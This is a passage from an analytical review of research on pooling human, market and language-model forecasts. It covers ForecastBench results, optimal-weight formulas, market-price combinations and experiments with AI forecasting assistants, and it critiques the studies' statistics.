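The contrarian prompt produced the least accurate forecasts, but combining them with the rescaled human forecasts worked best. It reduced the error of the human forecasts by 6.5%, compared with 2.7% for the ordinary prompt. The theory of opposite errors predicts this result, though the differences are small and reported without margins of error.

Rescaling people's forecasts helped far more, halving their error without any AI. The Bates–Granger formula implies that combining the original human forecasts with the contrarian ones, with a weight of about 29% on the contrarian ones, would have cut the squared error to roughly 0.0055, slightly worse than rescaling alone. So most of what a contrarian model could offer here is a correction that forecasters could make from past results anyway.

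However, weights learned from studies of one topic could produce large errors on another. Byun and Wilder fitted a combination of human and model predictions on all but one topic, then tested it on the remaining topic. Compared with a combination fitted on the test topic itself, its squared error was about six times as large for immigration attitudes but slightly smaller for gender norms.

### The doubtful ForecastBench correlation

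On ForecastBench, the correlation between people's errors and GPT-5's was 0.963, and no prompt brought it below 0.498. If the correlation really were 0.963, averaging people's forecasts with those of an equally accurate model would reduce their squared error by only about 2%.

But in the same table, the human forecasters have a mean squared error of 0.514. On yes-or-no questions this is the Brier score, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Superforecasters score about 0.08 on ForecastBench. A forecaster who scores 0.514 typically misses the outcome by 72 percentage points, which is like giving a 28% chance to everything that happened. GPT-5's score of 0.451 is also much worse than always answering 50%.

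The paper's appendix doesn't explain this. Byun and Wilder used 7,383 forecasts on 181 questions from ForecastBench's expert forecasters, not its sample of the public, so inexperience can't be the reason. A mistake in matching forecasts to outcomes seems more likely.

The contrarian prompt asked GPT-5 to move in the opposite direction from typical forecasters, and GPT-5's error fell from 0.451 to 0.216. An improvement that large suggests that the model's sincere forecasts mostly pointed the wrong way. Recording many outcomes backwards, with "yes" entered as "no", would produce a similar result, although nothing in the paper confirms that this happened.

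Recording outcomes in reverse would also inflate the correlation between forecasters' errors. If two forecasters both give 10% to an event that doesn't happen, but it is recorded as having happened, both appear to have missed by 90 points in the same direction. Suppose two forecasters have independent clues that are each right 90% of the time, and each answers 90% or 10% accordingly. The correlation between their errors is 0.36 if the outcomes are recorded correctly and 0.92 if they are all reversed.

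Even with perfect data, the 0.963 might not measure what the theory requires, which is how the noise in two forecasts varies together once the outcome is fixed. The table describes the figure as the correlation between human error and model error. If those errors are plain differences between forecast and outcome, they include the surprise that affects everyone, which can make them highly correlated even when the noise is not. The 0.963 should carry almost no weight until someone recalculates it. The social science figure is the better of the two because it doesn't have an implausible human score behind it.

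### Better models agree more with human crowds

Peng and colleagues cite Jeddi and colleagues (2026), who compared language models with combined human forecasts and found that more accurate models' forecasts correlated more strongly with the crowd's. This seems to make pooling less useful, since the most accurate models would differ least from people.

However, the correlation is between forecasts, and good forecasters will agree simply because they are both close to the truth. The table shows this for two forecasters who have independent clues and each give the probability that their own clue justifies.

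| How often each clue is right | Correlation of forecasts | Correlation of errors | Score of each | Score of their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.210 | 0.193 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.090 | 0.061 |

With better clues, the forecasts agree much more often, but their errors are less correlated, and averaging the forecasts cuts the score by 32% instead of 8%. So the pattern that Jeddi and colleagues found would appear even if models and people shared no mistakes.

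The same pattern would also appear if models became more accurate by absorbing the crowd's opinions, for example from articles that quote betting odds. That would make them much less useful in a pool. A researcher could separate the two explanations by checking whether, on questions the crowd got badly wrong, the better models were more likely than the worse ones to be wrong on the same side.

### Whether language models extrapolate

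In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the number experiment that had revealed people's extrapolation. They showed each model a chart of 40 values from the kind of random series that Afrouzi and colleagues used, and had it forecast over five rounds. They ran 100 series at each of six levels of carry-over, from none of each value to all of it, and estimated the carry-over that each model's forecasts implied.

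When forecasting one period ahead, three large models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) were close to the correct figure at every level of persistence. Like people, three smaller models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) forecast as though values lasted longer than they did, and they overestimated persistence most when little carried over from one period to the next.

The large models also overestimated persistence when forecasting five periods ahead, as people do. This may be less serious than it sounds, because the measure magnifies small errors at long range. If 20% of a value carries over each period, almost nothing is left after five. But if a model's five-period forecast still includes 5% of the latest value, the measure implies a carry-over of 55% per period.

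Bini and colleagues also told the large models that a fixed share of each value carried over to the next, but not how large the share was. This made the models' forecasts more biased, although the same kind of information had made no difference to people. The researchers suspect that extra information can overload a model.

How much pooling would reduce people's bias depends on the model. In the series where 60% carries over, people forecast as though 85% did. Averaging their forecasts with those of a model that forecasts correctly would bring the figure to 72.5% and remove half of the bias. Averaging them with those of a small model that also extrapolates would remove less. Canceling the bias completely would require a model that behaved as though only 35% carried over, and none of the six models erred in that direction.

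In the same study, Bini and colleagues also gave four large models ten standard psychology questions about beliefs, on topics such as the gambler's fallacy and the neglect of sample size. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly most of the time, while Llama 3 70B did so for only five. The models' wrong answers were mostly the ones people usually give. A pool of people and models could therefore contain errors of many sizes but few in opposite directions.

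Prompts didn't change this much. Asking 12 models to think like a rational investor raised the share of correct answers to the belief questions by 3.3 percentage points, an increase barely distinguishable from chance. Asking them to think like an ordinary retail investor had no significant effect. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and the trend from small to large models suggests that current ones may extrapolate less on simple series.

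#### Forecasts of the economy and the stock market

A language model has more to imitate when it forecasts the economy than when it forecasts a series of random numbers. Bybee surveyed a language model's economic expectations and found that it extrapolated stock returns but underreacted when forecasting macroeconomic variables, which describe the economy as a whole. About 60% of the investors in Atmaz and colleagues' survey data also extrapolated returns, so adding the model to a poll of investors would strengthen the majority's bias. Bini and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that language models' forecasts of stock returns contain biases common among people.

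The difference between returns and macroeconomic variables suggests that a model need not be an extrapolator by nature. A model that underreacts to economic news resembles Pennings's smoothers, and it could offset the errors of economists who overreact, but not of those who also underreact.

Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the characteristics of real participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the economic data available at the time, then had it answer the survey in each role. Its answers resembled the humans' forecasts but were often more accurate, particularly at medium and long horizons. The researchers attribute this to the model extracting information hidden in past human forecasts without repeating people's systematic biases. The model may also have seen some of the actual outcomes in its training data, which would make it look better at forecasting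 than it is.

If their explanation is right, such a model is a cleaned-up version of the human consensus. It could replace the economists' average forecast, but combining the two would probably add little accuracy, because much of the model's information comes from those economists.

### Whether AI forecasters now match the best people

The value of a pool depends on the forecasters' accuracy as well as on how correlated their errors are, because a much less accurate forecaster may deserve little or no weight.

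*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced ForecastBench and found that leading models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo did about as well as the median of people with little or no forecasting experience. The models did significantly worse than the superforecasters' median, even when given news articles and the crowd's forecasts. Bastani and colleagues later found that models were improving by about 0.016 Brier points a year and projected that they would catch up in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

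The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that this had probably happened. The top system came from Cassi AI, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system is itself a pool, because it collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. It also writes sub-questions and searches for recent information.

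"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". For Cassi the p-value was 0.41, so a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur 41% of the time if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. For the xAI and DeepMind systems the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16, and a longer test might well show that these systems are still slightly behind the superforecasters.

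ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from regular series such as share prices and economic statistics, and AI systems had matched superforecasters on these by May. In a preliminary ranking that uses only dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters. Market questions come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and often require judgment about a one-off event. Cassi's system was among the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

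#### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, the company that publishes superforecasters' probabilities, disputes the comparison between superforecasters and AI systems in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters' answers date from July 2024, and most of them worked alone and updated little. The AI systems have improved since then, while the human score has changed only through a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of newer questions. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

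Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but good evidence supports the point about teams, since people in the intelligence tournament forecast better in teams than alone. If superforecasters gained a similar amount from working in teams, they would outperform a system that had only just matched superforecasters working alone.

Good Judgment also argues that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really questions about a dataset. A system that looks up climate data can answer that one without much judgment about unusual events.

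#### Metaculus's professional forecasters

Metaculus avoids relying on an old human score by running regular contests between AI systems and its own professional forecasters, called Pros. Spiro recounts that the systems improved steadily through 2024 and 2025 but stayed behind the Pros. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) also reports that models did worse than experts on questions from two quarters of these contests. According to Good Judgment, Metaculus still says the Pros have led every quarterly contest "by a large margin".

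These results don't directly contradict the Forecasting Research Institute's. Different AI systems enter the two competitions, and on Metaculus the Pros' forecasts are as recent as the systems'. Metaculus's questions also resolve quickly, which may favour people who follow the news closely, though it could equally favour a system that can search the web all day. Still, the Metaculus results make it risky to conclude from ForecastBench alone that the best human forecasters no longer have an advantage.

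#### Copying the market

Some of the models' accuracy on market questions may come from the market prices they are given. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5 closely followed the prices it was given, and complains that nobody has examined whether the current top systems do the same. If they do, they add little to a pool that already includes the market.

Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test that shows how an AI system can share people's mistakes even when it does its own research. The newspaper compared forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024 from an AI system, the market and superforecasters. The AI did about as well as the market. In its written reasoning for the April 2026 meeting, it reported relying heavily on trackers based on market prices. The Financial Times concluded that the system could not yet identify where the market was wrong.

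Good Judgment contrasts this with the September 2025 meeting, when superforecasters gave a 100% chance of a rate cut while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was for a time below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but a forecast of 92% scores 0.006 and one of 88% scores 0.014, so the superforecasters gained very little on this question by being certain, and a surprise decision would have worsened their score by far more. The case does show that forecasters' errors can differ from the market's only if they are willing to depart from the market price.

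#### The next superforecaster round

The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment objected that the results of another single round would also go out of date, and called instead for a continuing contest in which people and AI systems update their forecasts in public.

The institute also planned to add quantile questions, which ask for quantities instead of probabilities. For example, a question might ask for the figure that a forecaster thinks next month's inflation has a 10% chance of exceeding. These questions could help show how far superforecasters and AI systems make the same mistakes, because researchers could count how often the true figure falls between the two groups' answers, which they can't do with probabilities.

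## Language model forecasts averaged with markets and human crowds

Researchers can test whether people and language models improve each other's forecasts without quantile questions, by averaging the two sets of probabilities and checking the Brier score. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) did this in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, using questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024, when models were much weaker than they are now.

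"Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd" first compared two crowds on 31 yes-or-no questions: the 925 people who had entered at least one forecast in a tournament, and 12 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and several small open models. The models' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.20 and the people's had 0.19, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The difference was far from statistically significant, but with so few questions the study could rule out only a difference larger than about 0.08. The models also leaned towards "yes", with an average answer of 57% when 45% of the events happened. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than either crowd, but it had failed to beat the 50% rule in an earlier tournament, so few people would have relied on it beforehand.

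Schoenegger and colleagues had GPT-4 and Claude 2 make a forecast, then told them the human median and invited them to revise. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. The researchers reported accuracy gains of 17% to 28%. But a plain average of the machine forecast and the human median scored about 0.12, so averaging made better use of the human forecast than the models did.

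The evidence for that last step is weaker than its p-values (0.011 and 0.001) suggest, because the researchers counted three answers per question as separate forecasts. They also compared the average with the models' revised forecasts, not with the human median alone. The result therefore favours averaging over asking a model to revise its forecast, but it doesn't show that the average was more accurate than the human median.

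### A stronger system against market prices

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison with a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents search the news separately and each gives a probability. Another agent investigates their disagreements, searches again and can change the average. A final step moves the result toward 0 or 1, extremizing it by a fixed factor of about 1.73.

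They tested the system on 76 ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets and on 322 markets that closed in April and May 2025, forecasting each of the 322 at five dates. They called the second group liquid, although a market needed only 5,000 traded contracts to qualify. For each group, they found the weighted average of the system's forecast and the market price that scored best, using positive weights that added up to one. The table shows the weights with 95% intervals and the pool's score on forecasts left out of the fitting.

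| | ForecastBench market questions | Liquid markets |
|---|---|---|
| Market price's score | 0.097 | 0.111 |
| AIA Forecaster's score | 0.075 | 0.126 |
| Weight on AIA Forecaster | 87% (42% to 100%) | 33% (12% to 47%) |
| Weight on market price | 14% (0% to 58%) | 67% (53% to 80%) |
| Pool's score | 0.079 | 0.106 |

On the liquid markets the system was clearly worse than the price, yet it received a third of the weight, and the pool beat the price by about 4%. The weights add up to one, so the two intervals should mirror each other, and either the 12% or the 80% is probably a misprint. The 1,610 forecasts concern only 322 events, so the true uncertainty could be larger than the intervals imply.

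On the ForecastBench questions, the pool did slightly worse than the system alone. The system had already received the market price, which improved its score from 0.085 to 0.075, so pooling its forecast with the price counted the same information twice. The price therefore did help, although Alur and colleagues conclude that it added nothing.

The AIA Forecaster's liquid-market result seems to differ from Vaticinus Research's finding that leading models added almost nothing to a liquid market's price, possibly because the AIA Forecaster is an elaborate pool with good news search. A market with 5,000 contracts may also be fairly easy to improve on.

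### How a worse forecast can improve a better one

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out exactly when a model helps someone who already has a forecast. Write g for the forecast already available, which may come from a market, a crowd or a statistical model, and f for the language model's forecast. The pool is

g + λ(f − g)

The pool equals the outside forecast when λ is 0 and the model's forecast when λ is 1. In their example, a market gives a 70% chance that the Federal Reserve will cut interest rates and a model gives 55%. With λ at 0.2, the pool moves a fifth of the way from the market's forecast to the model's, to 67%.

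Now write d for the disagreement, f − g, and e for the outside forecast's error, g − y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The pool's error is e + λd. Squaring this and averaging over many questions, which the letter E stands for, gives the pool's expected Brier score:

E[e²] + 2λE[de] + λ²E[d²]

The first term is the outside forecast's own score. The whole expression is lowest at

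λ* = −E[de] / E[d²]

Putting this value back into the score shows how much the best pool gains over the outside forecast alone:

gain = E[de]² / E[d²]

The sign of the best weight on the model depends on E[de], the average product of the disagreement and the market's error. If the model tends to be below the price when the price is too high and above it when the price is too low, E[de] is negative and the pool should move towards the model. If E[de] is zero, the best weight is zero however widely the two forecasts differ. If E[de] is positive, the pool should move away from the model. The best weight is the Bates–Granger weight without the assumption that both forecasters are unbiased.

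Suppose events happen 67% of the time when the market price is 70% and the model's forecast is 55%. The price is 3 points too high on average, so the best weight on the model is (0.15 × 0.03)/0.15², or 0.2. The expected Brier scores are 0.2220 for the price, 0.2355 for the model and 0.2211 for the pool. Adding the model improves the market's forecast even though the model is much worse on its own. The gain is only 0.0009 because most of the score comes from uncertainty that nobody could have removed.

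In this example the true rate, 67%, lies between the two forecasts. A best weight between 0 and 1 means that something like this holds on average, which is the closest probabilities come to bracketing. A model that uses information traders have missed would produce the same pattern, so the weight doesn't prove that the market and the model are habitually biased in opposite directions.

Setting λ to 1 gives the model's own score, which leads to a useful relation:

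model's score − outside score = (1 − 2λ*) × E[d²]

A model that scores worse than the market therefore has a best weight below one half, but it can still help if that weight isn't zero. A plain average beats the market only if the best weight is above one quarter. The AIA Forecaster's liquid-market results fit these formulas well. Its 33% weight, together with its score and the market's, implies a typical disagreement of about 21 points and a best pooled score of 0.106, matching the score Alur and colleagues found. A plain average would have scored about 0.107, so using the best weight made little difference.

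### Weak models on 4,974 questions

Tiwari and colleagues tested this on 4,974 resolved yes-or-no questions. The outside forecasts came from prediction markets for 2,941 questions, human crowds for 1,513 and averages of statistical models for 520. The language models were two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models and two of Meta's Llama models, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The researchers gave each model the question, the date and the rules for settling it, but not the outside forecast or any news.

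The researchers went through the questions in date order and fitted the pool's weights only on questions that had already resolved. They estimated one set of weights across all questions and a separate set for each source, then blended the two. The general weights dominated for sources with few resolved questions, and the two sets counted equally for a source with 50. The researchers then recalibrated the pool on its own past forecasts. They also recalibrated the outside forecast, so that gains from recalibration alone would not be attributed to the models.

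The recalibrated outside forecast scored 0.0757, where lower is better. The best single model scored 0.0946, which is 24.94% worse, and a pool of all four models scored 0.0873. Pooling the models with the outside forecasts gave a score of 0.0732, which is 3.35% better than the outside forecast (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%). Using the same weights for every source would have reduced the improvement to 1.91%. About a fifth of the fitted weights were negative, and forbidding negative weights reduced the improvement to 2.47%, so part of the gain came from moving the pool away from some models' forecasts.

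The gain varied a great deal by source. The table shows six of the nine.

| Source of the outside forecast | Questions | Outside forecast's score | Pool's score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket (real money) | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 | 0.6% |
| Manifold (play money) | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 | 5.1% |
| Crowd questions from ForecastBench | 912 | 0.0582 | 0.0552 | 5.2% |
| INFER, a crowd-forecasting site | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 | 6.7% |
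| Statistical models of US economic series | 214 | 0.1678 | 0.1600 | 4.7% |
| Statistical models of financial prices | 95 | 0.2418 | 0.2415 | 0.1% |

The improvement over Polymarket's prices was not distinguishable from zero, which agrees with Vaticinus Research. So nearly all of the overall gain came from sources with less money or fewer people behind the forecast.

Tiwari and colleagues checked this more directly by ranking the market and crowd questions by how many people or how much trading each had attracted. The models' combined weight averaged 20% in the quietest quarter of questions and 3% in the busiest. In a separate, simpler test on later questions, the gain fell from 0.0020 in the quietest quarter to 0.0001 in the busiest. A large crowd's forecast probably already reflects most of the information a model has. Busy markets may also differ in other ways, although the pattern remained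 after controls for the source, the time left and how close the price was to 0 or 100%.

#### Showing the model the outside forecast

In another version of the experiment, the models saw the outside forecast before answering. Their average score improved from 0.1017 to 0.0979, but their value to the pool fell by more than half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. The same thing happened in the lamp shop when the forecaster who predicted reversals saw his colleague's forecast and moved his own towards it.

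However, simple copying can't be the whole explanation. If a model moved 40% of the way towards the outside forecast on every question, each disagreement would shrink by 40%, but the gain formula would give the same value because a larger weight would offset the smaller disagreements. In the experiment, the average disagreement fell from 12.6 points to 7.2. Uniform copying of that size would have raised the models' weight from 13% to about 23%, but the weight fell to 6%. The models' disagreements must have shrunk more where they were useful, or the models must have lost information when they reasoned from someone else's number.

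This suggests asking a model for its forecast before showing it the price. The order matters less to someone who doesn't plan to pool the forecast, since the models were more accurate after seeing the outside forecast.

#### How far the result carries over

These models are weak by current standards, and none of them could search for news. In a small live test by Alur and colleagues on 64 markets that closed in August 2025, the AIA Forecaster did much better with search, scoring 0.100 compared with 0.361 without it. The market price scored 0.111, but 64 questions are too few to tell whether the system with search was better than the market. A current system might therefore add more than 3.35%. It might also add less, because a system that reads the same news as the traders would tend to agree with them more.

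A bigger worry is that Tiwari and colleagues collected the models' forecasts after the events had happened. They used only questions asked at least 31 days after each model's stated training cutoff, but they acknowledge that this can't rule out leaks. If a model had already seen an outcome, its disagreement with the market would look like forecasting skill. As a check, the researchers held out 1,173 questions from 26 February 2026 onward. The gain on these was 0.0023, close to the original 0.0025, but its interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049, so this test alone isn't enough to confirm that the models help.

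### A tournament in which the model did better alone

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, found no such benefit from pooling people's predictions with those of more accurate models. The task was to predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. The researchers collected all the predictions in late 2025, while the projects were still raising funds, so no model could have seen the outcomes.

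The models and the people all worked from the same anonymous project summaries of about 500 words. Each of 19 models compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, and its ranking ordered the projects by the number of comparisons they won. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects. The researchers measured the correlation between each ranking and the actual one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the expected result of guessing.

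Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the best ranking, with a correlation of 0.74. The best investor reached 0.45, the worst 0.04 and the managers as a group 0.19. Weighting Gemini and the best investor equally gave a correlation of 0.67, below Gemini's own. Of the pairs the researchers tried, only Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini did better together than the stronger of the two did alone, reaching 0.77, and that gain was not significant.

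A formula for the correlation between an outcome and the average of two standardized forecasts helps explain why. If r₁ and r₂ are the forecasters' own correlations with the outcome and r₁₂ is the correlation between their forecasts, the average has a correlation of

(r₁ + r₂) / √(2(1 + r₁₂))

If we treat the rank correlations as ordinary correlations, a result of 0.67 implies that the investor's ranking and Gemini's had a correlation of about 0.58. That is at the top of the range Csaszar and colleagues report between the investors and the leading models. At that correlation, even the best fixed weighting, with about 5% on the investor, would have left the result at 0.74.

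| Correlation between the two rankings | Equal weights | Ideal weights | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The investor's lower skill hurt the pool because the investor mostly agreed with the model and was wrong more often when they differed. A plain average of the model and an equally skilled investor who disagreed with it more would therefore have beaten the model alone.

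The tournament's design also gave people little chance to help. Everyone read the same summary, so an investor who knew the industry had few extra facts to draw on. A market price, by contrast, contains information that Tiwari and colleagues' models never saw. A constant bias also doesn't affect a ranking, just as it doesn't affect R² in sales forecasting, so pooling an optimist with a pessimist couldn't improve the result by cancelling their biases.

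Equal weights were a further disadvantage. Tiwari and colleagues learned their weights from thousands of resolved questions, and their models' combined weight was mostly well below the one-quarter threshold. A plain average would therefore probably have been worse than the outside forecast there too. With 30 projects, there was almost no data to learn weights from.

The evidence is too uncertain to support the "augmentation trap" that Csaszar and colleagues warn about, in which human judgment makes a better machine forecast worse. Even the gap of 0.29 between Gemini and the best investor had a p-value of 0.063, so the much smaller drop from 0.74 to 0.67 could easily be luck. Gemini's 0.74 was also the best of 19 results, while the average model reached 0.51. When the researchers repeated the test on 26 other projects, the correlation between the models' performance in the two rounds was only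 about 0.54. A manager choosing a model beforehand could easily have picked a worse one than Gemini, and pooling protects against that.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could improve the judgments of more accurate models. Neuroscientists and three versions of Meta's Llama 2 read two abstracts of the same study, one genuine and one with altered results, and tried to pick the genuine one. The models were slightly more accurate than the people. A regression combined their answers using a learned weight for each team member and that member's confidence in each answer. Adding human judgments improved every team of models, and a person and a model together beat two models.

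When Yáñez and colleagues left confidence out when combining predictions, adding people no longer reliably improved the teams. People seem to have helped because they were more often right when they felt sure, which a fixed weight can't take into account. The researchers deliberately avoided the best models for the task because a much better teammate may leave people with nothing to add.

### When a model has most to add to a price

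The weights in an average could also vary with the state of the market. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) had ten models forecast 150 markets on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, without seeing the prices. The models forecast each market at five points between its opening and its close, and each model's Brier score was compared with that of the market price at the same moment.

Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the ten models, scored 17% better than the price just after a market opened and 6% better a quarter of the way through. It was 14% worse by the halfway point and 83% worse just before closing. Even at the start, only four models beat the price. Early prices may reflect only a few trades, while late ones reflect months of news.

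Whether a model could compete with the market also depended heavily on the market price. When the price was between 40% and 60%, Claude scored 30% better than the market, and seven of the ten models beat it. When the price was below 10% or above 90%, every model did much worse than the market, and Claude scored 69% worse.

Lee and colleagues also looked at the 303 forecasts in which Claude differed from the market price by more than 20 points. Claude won 81% of these disagreements in markets priced near 50%, but only 20% in markets priced below 10% or above 90%. If those extreme prices had been right, however, Claude should have won less than 10% of the time. This suggests that the prices were slightly too extreme and that moving them a little towards Claude's forecasts would have improved them. The evidence for this is 81 forecasts, some of which probably concern the same market at different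 dates, and Lee and colleagues give no margins of error for any of these results.

Lee and colleagues tried averaging models in pairs, and no pair beat the market overall. Adding the market price to the average would probably have worked better. Claude's overall score was only 7% worse than the market's, and the two forecasts were often far apart, which together favour pooling under the diversity theorem. Lee and colleagues also report modest correlations, from 0.19 to 0.41, between the sizes of the models' errors and the market's. As with SAGE, these correlations show that the models and the market did badly on different questions, but not that their errors had opposite signs.

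Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, averaged a language model's forecasts with market prices. They used 856 Kalshi markets on whether a company would say a particular word in its next earnings call, a task that ought to suit a language model. A week before each call, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 received the company's previous transcript and recent news. The table shows how the model's score improved as the researchers gave it more help.

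| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with no background | 0.2635 |
| With transcript and news | 0.1991 |
| With transcript, news and the market price | 0.1674 |
| The same, with instructions to start from the price and update it | 0.1470 |
| Market price alone | 0.1402 |
| 70% market price, 30% updated forecast | 0.1392 |

The final mixture scored 0.7% better than the market price. Kim and colleagues give no interval for this gain, and in one passage they put the market's score at 0.1441 instead of 0.1402, a difference about four times as large as the gain. The formulas from Tiwari and colleagues suggest that better weights wouldn't have helped much. The three scores imply an ideal weight on the model of about 27%, close to the 30% that Kim and colleagues used, and a largest possible gain of about 0.001. But the model in the mixture had already been given the price. Judging by what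 happened when Tiwari and colleagues showed their models the outside forecast, the less accurate forecast based only on the transcript and news might have improved the pool more.

As in Lee and colleagues' markets, the model did best when traders were unsure. The updated forecast and the price fell on opposite sides of 50% in 70 markets. In the 38 where the price was between 50% and 70%, the model was closer to the outcome 22 times, little better than chance. In the other 32, it was closer only 6 times.

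## People who forecast with a language model's help

A fixed formula, such as 70% market price and 30% language model, uses the same weights on every question. A person who consults a model before forecasting can change the weights each time, following the model on subjects she knows little about and overruling it on those she knows well. Her forecasts could beat any fixed average, but only if she can tell when the model is right.

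Another difference appears when many people consult the same model. Suppose 20 people forecast a shop's lamp sales. Each person typically misses by 10 lamps and the model by 6. The errors are independent and as likely to be high as low. The table shows the expected squared errors if everyone mixes the model's forecast into their own with the same weight.

| Weight everyone gives the model | One person's squared error | Squared error of the 20 people's average |
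|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 5.0 |
| 12% | 78 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 34 | 10.3 |
| 74% | 26 | 20.1 |

A person minimizes her own error by giving the model's forecast 74% of the weight. If all 20 people do that, every forecast contains most of the model's error, which averaging can't remove, and the crowd's error is four times what it would have been without the model. The crowd's error is lowest when each person gives the model 12%, close to the 14% that SAGE's volunteers gave their statistical model.

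*Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which advice from an AI made individuals more accurate but also made their answers more alike. In simulations based on the experimental data, groups of advised people were far less effective than groups without AI. Personalizing the advice worked well for both individuals and groups. It is unclear whether AI is already making public forecasts more alike, because Spiro's test of whether model bias had spread to the Metaculus crowd was too weak to settle the question.

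### A good assistant and a deliberately bad one

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested how an AI assistant affects individual forecasters. On 21 November 2023, people recruited online forecast six quantities for the end of the year, including a share index, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea and the dollar's value in roubles. The researchers registered their main analyses in advance and had usable data from 991 participants.

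Each person got a chat window with one of three assistants, assigned at random, and had to use it at least once. The good assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo with instructions based on superforecasters' habits, such as starting from how often similar events have happened. The bad assistant was the same model with instructions to be overconfident and ignore those base rates. The control group got DaVinci-003, an older and weaker OpenAI model, with instructions not to forecast.

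The researchers divided errors on each question by the control group's spread to average across questions. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant and 0.64 with the bad one, so the assisted groups' errors were 24% and 28% lower than the control group's. The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant, although the good assistant was more accurate on all six questions when the researchers asked it for forecasts directly.

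Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model helps people think, but there may be a simpler reason for the improvement. Participants could type any number, and some answers were wildly wrong. The bad assistant's forecast for the number of commercial flights was 46% too high, which would still help someone who didn't know the right order of magnitude.

#### The bitcoin question

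One question asked for the bitcoin network's hash rate, a measure of its computing speed. Many people in the control and good-assistant groups gave answers far too low, and some seem to have given bitcoin's price in dollars instead. The median answer with the bad assistant was about 100,000 times higher and happened to be much closer to the truth. Without this question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%, and the difference between them became significant. The researchers excluded the question only after seeing the data, and they say the result needs replication.

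The question also determined the result of their test of whether an assistant damages the wisdom of the crowd. The table compares the average person's error with the error of the group's median forecast.

| Assistant | Average person, all questions | Median, all questions | Average person, without bitcoin | Median, without bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Good | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
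| Bad | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

People with the bad assistant formed the most accurate crowd when all six questions were counted, but the least accurate when the bitcoin question was left out. Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that their data don't show a consistent effect in either direction. They compared only the accuracy of the medians, so the test provides little evidence about how much the assistants reduced the variety of people's forecasts.

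Still, the last two columns resemble the lamp example. People with the bad assistant were individually more accurate than the control group, but their median was less accurate. Taking the median removed more than three-quarters of the average error in the control group, but only about two-fifths with the bad assistant. The researchers call this assistant "noisy", but its answers were too high on all six questions when it was asked directly, so it probably pushed its users in the same direction. The comparison covers only five questions, so it is weak evidence at most.

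The two assistants also erred in opposite directions on five of the six questions, with the good one too low and the bad one too high. Averaging their forecasts would have beaten the good assistant on only two of those five, the share index and the bitcoin question. When two forecasts fall on opposite sides of the truth, their plain average beats the better one only if the worse error is less than three times as large, and the bad assistant's error exceeded that limit on the other three questions.

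The experiment can't show whether an assistant is better than none, because even the control group had a chatbot. The researchers also didn't score the assistants' own forecasts on the same scale as people's, so nobody can tell whether the people added anything. The researchers expect that any contribution from people may be temporary, as in chess, where a human partner made a difference for about ten years before computers became much stronger.

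### A small pilot on Polymarket

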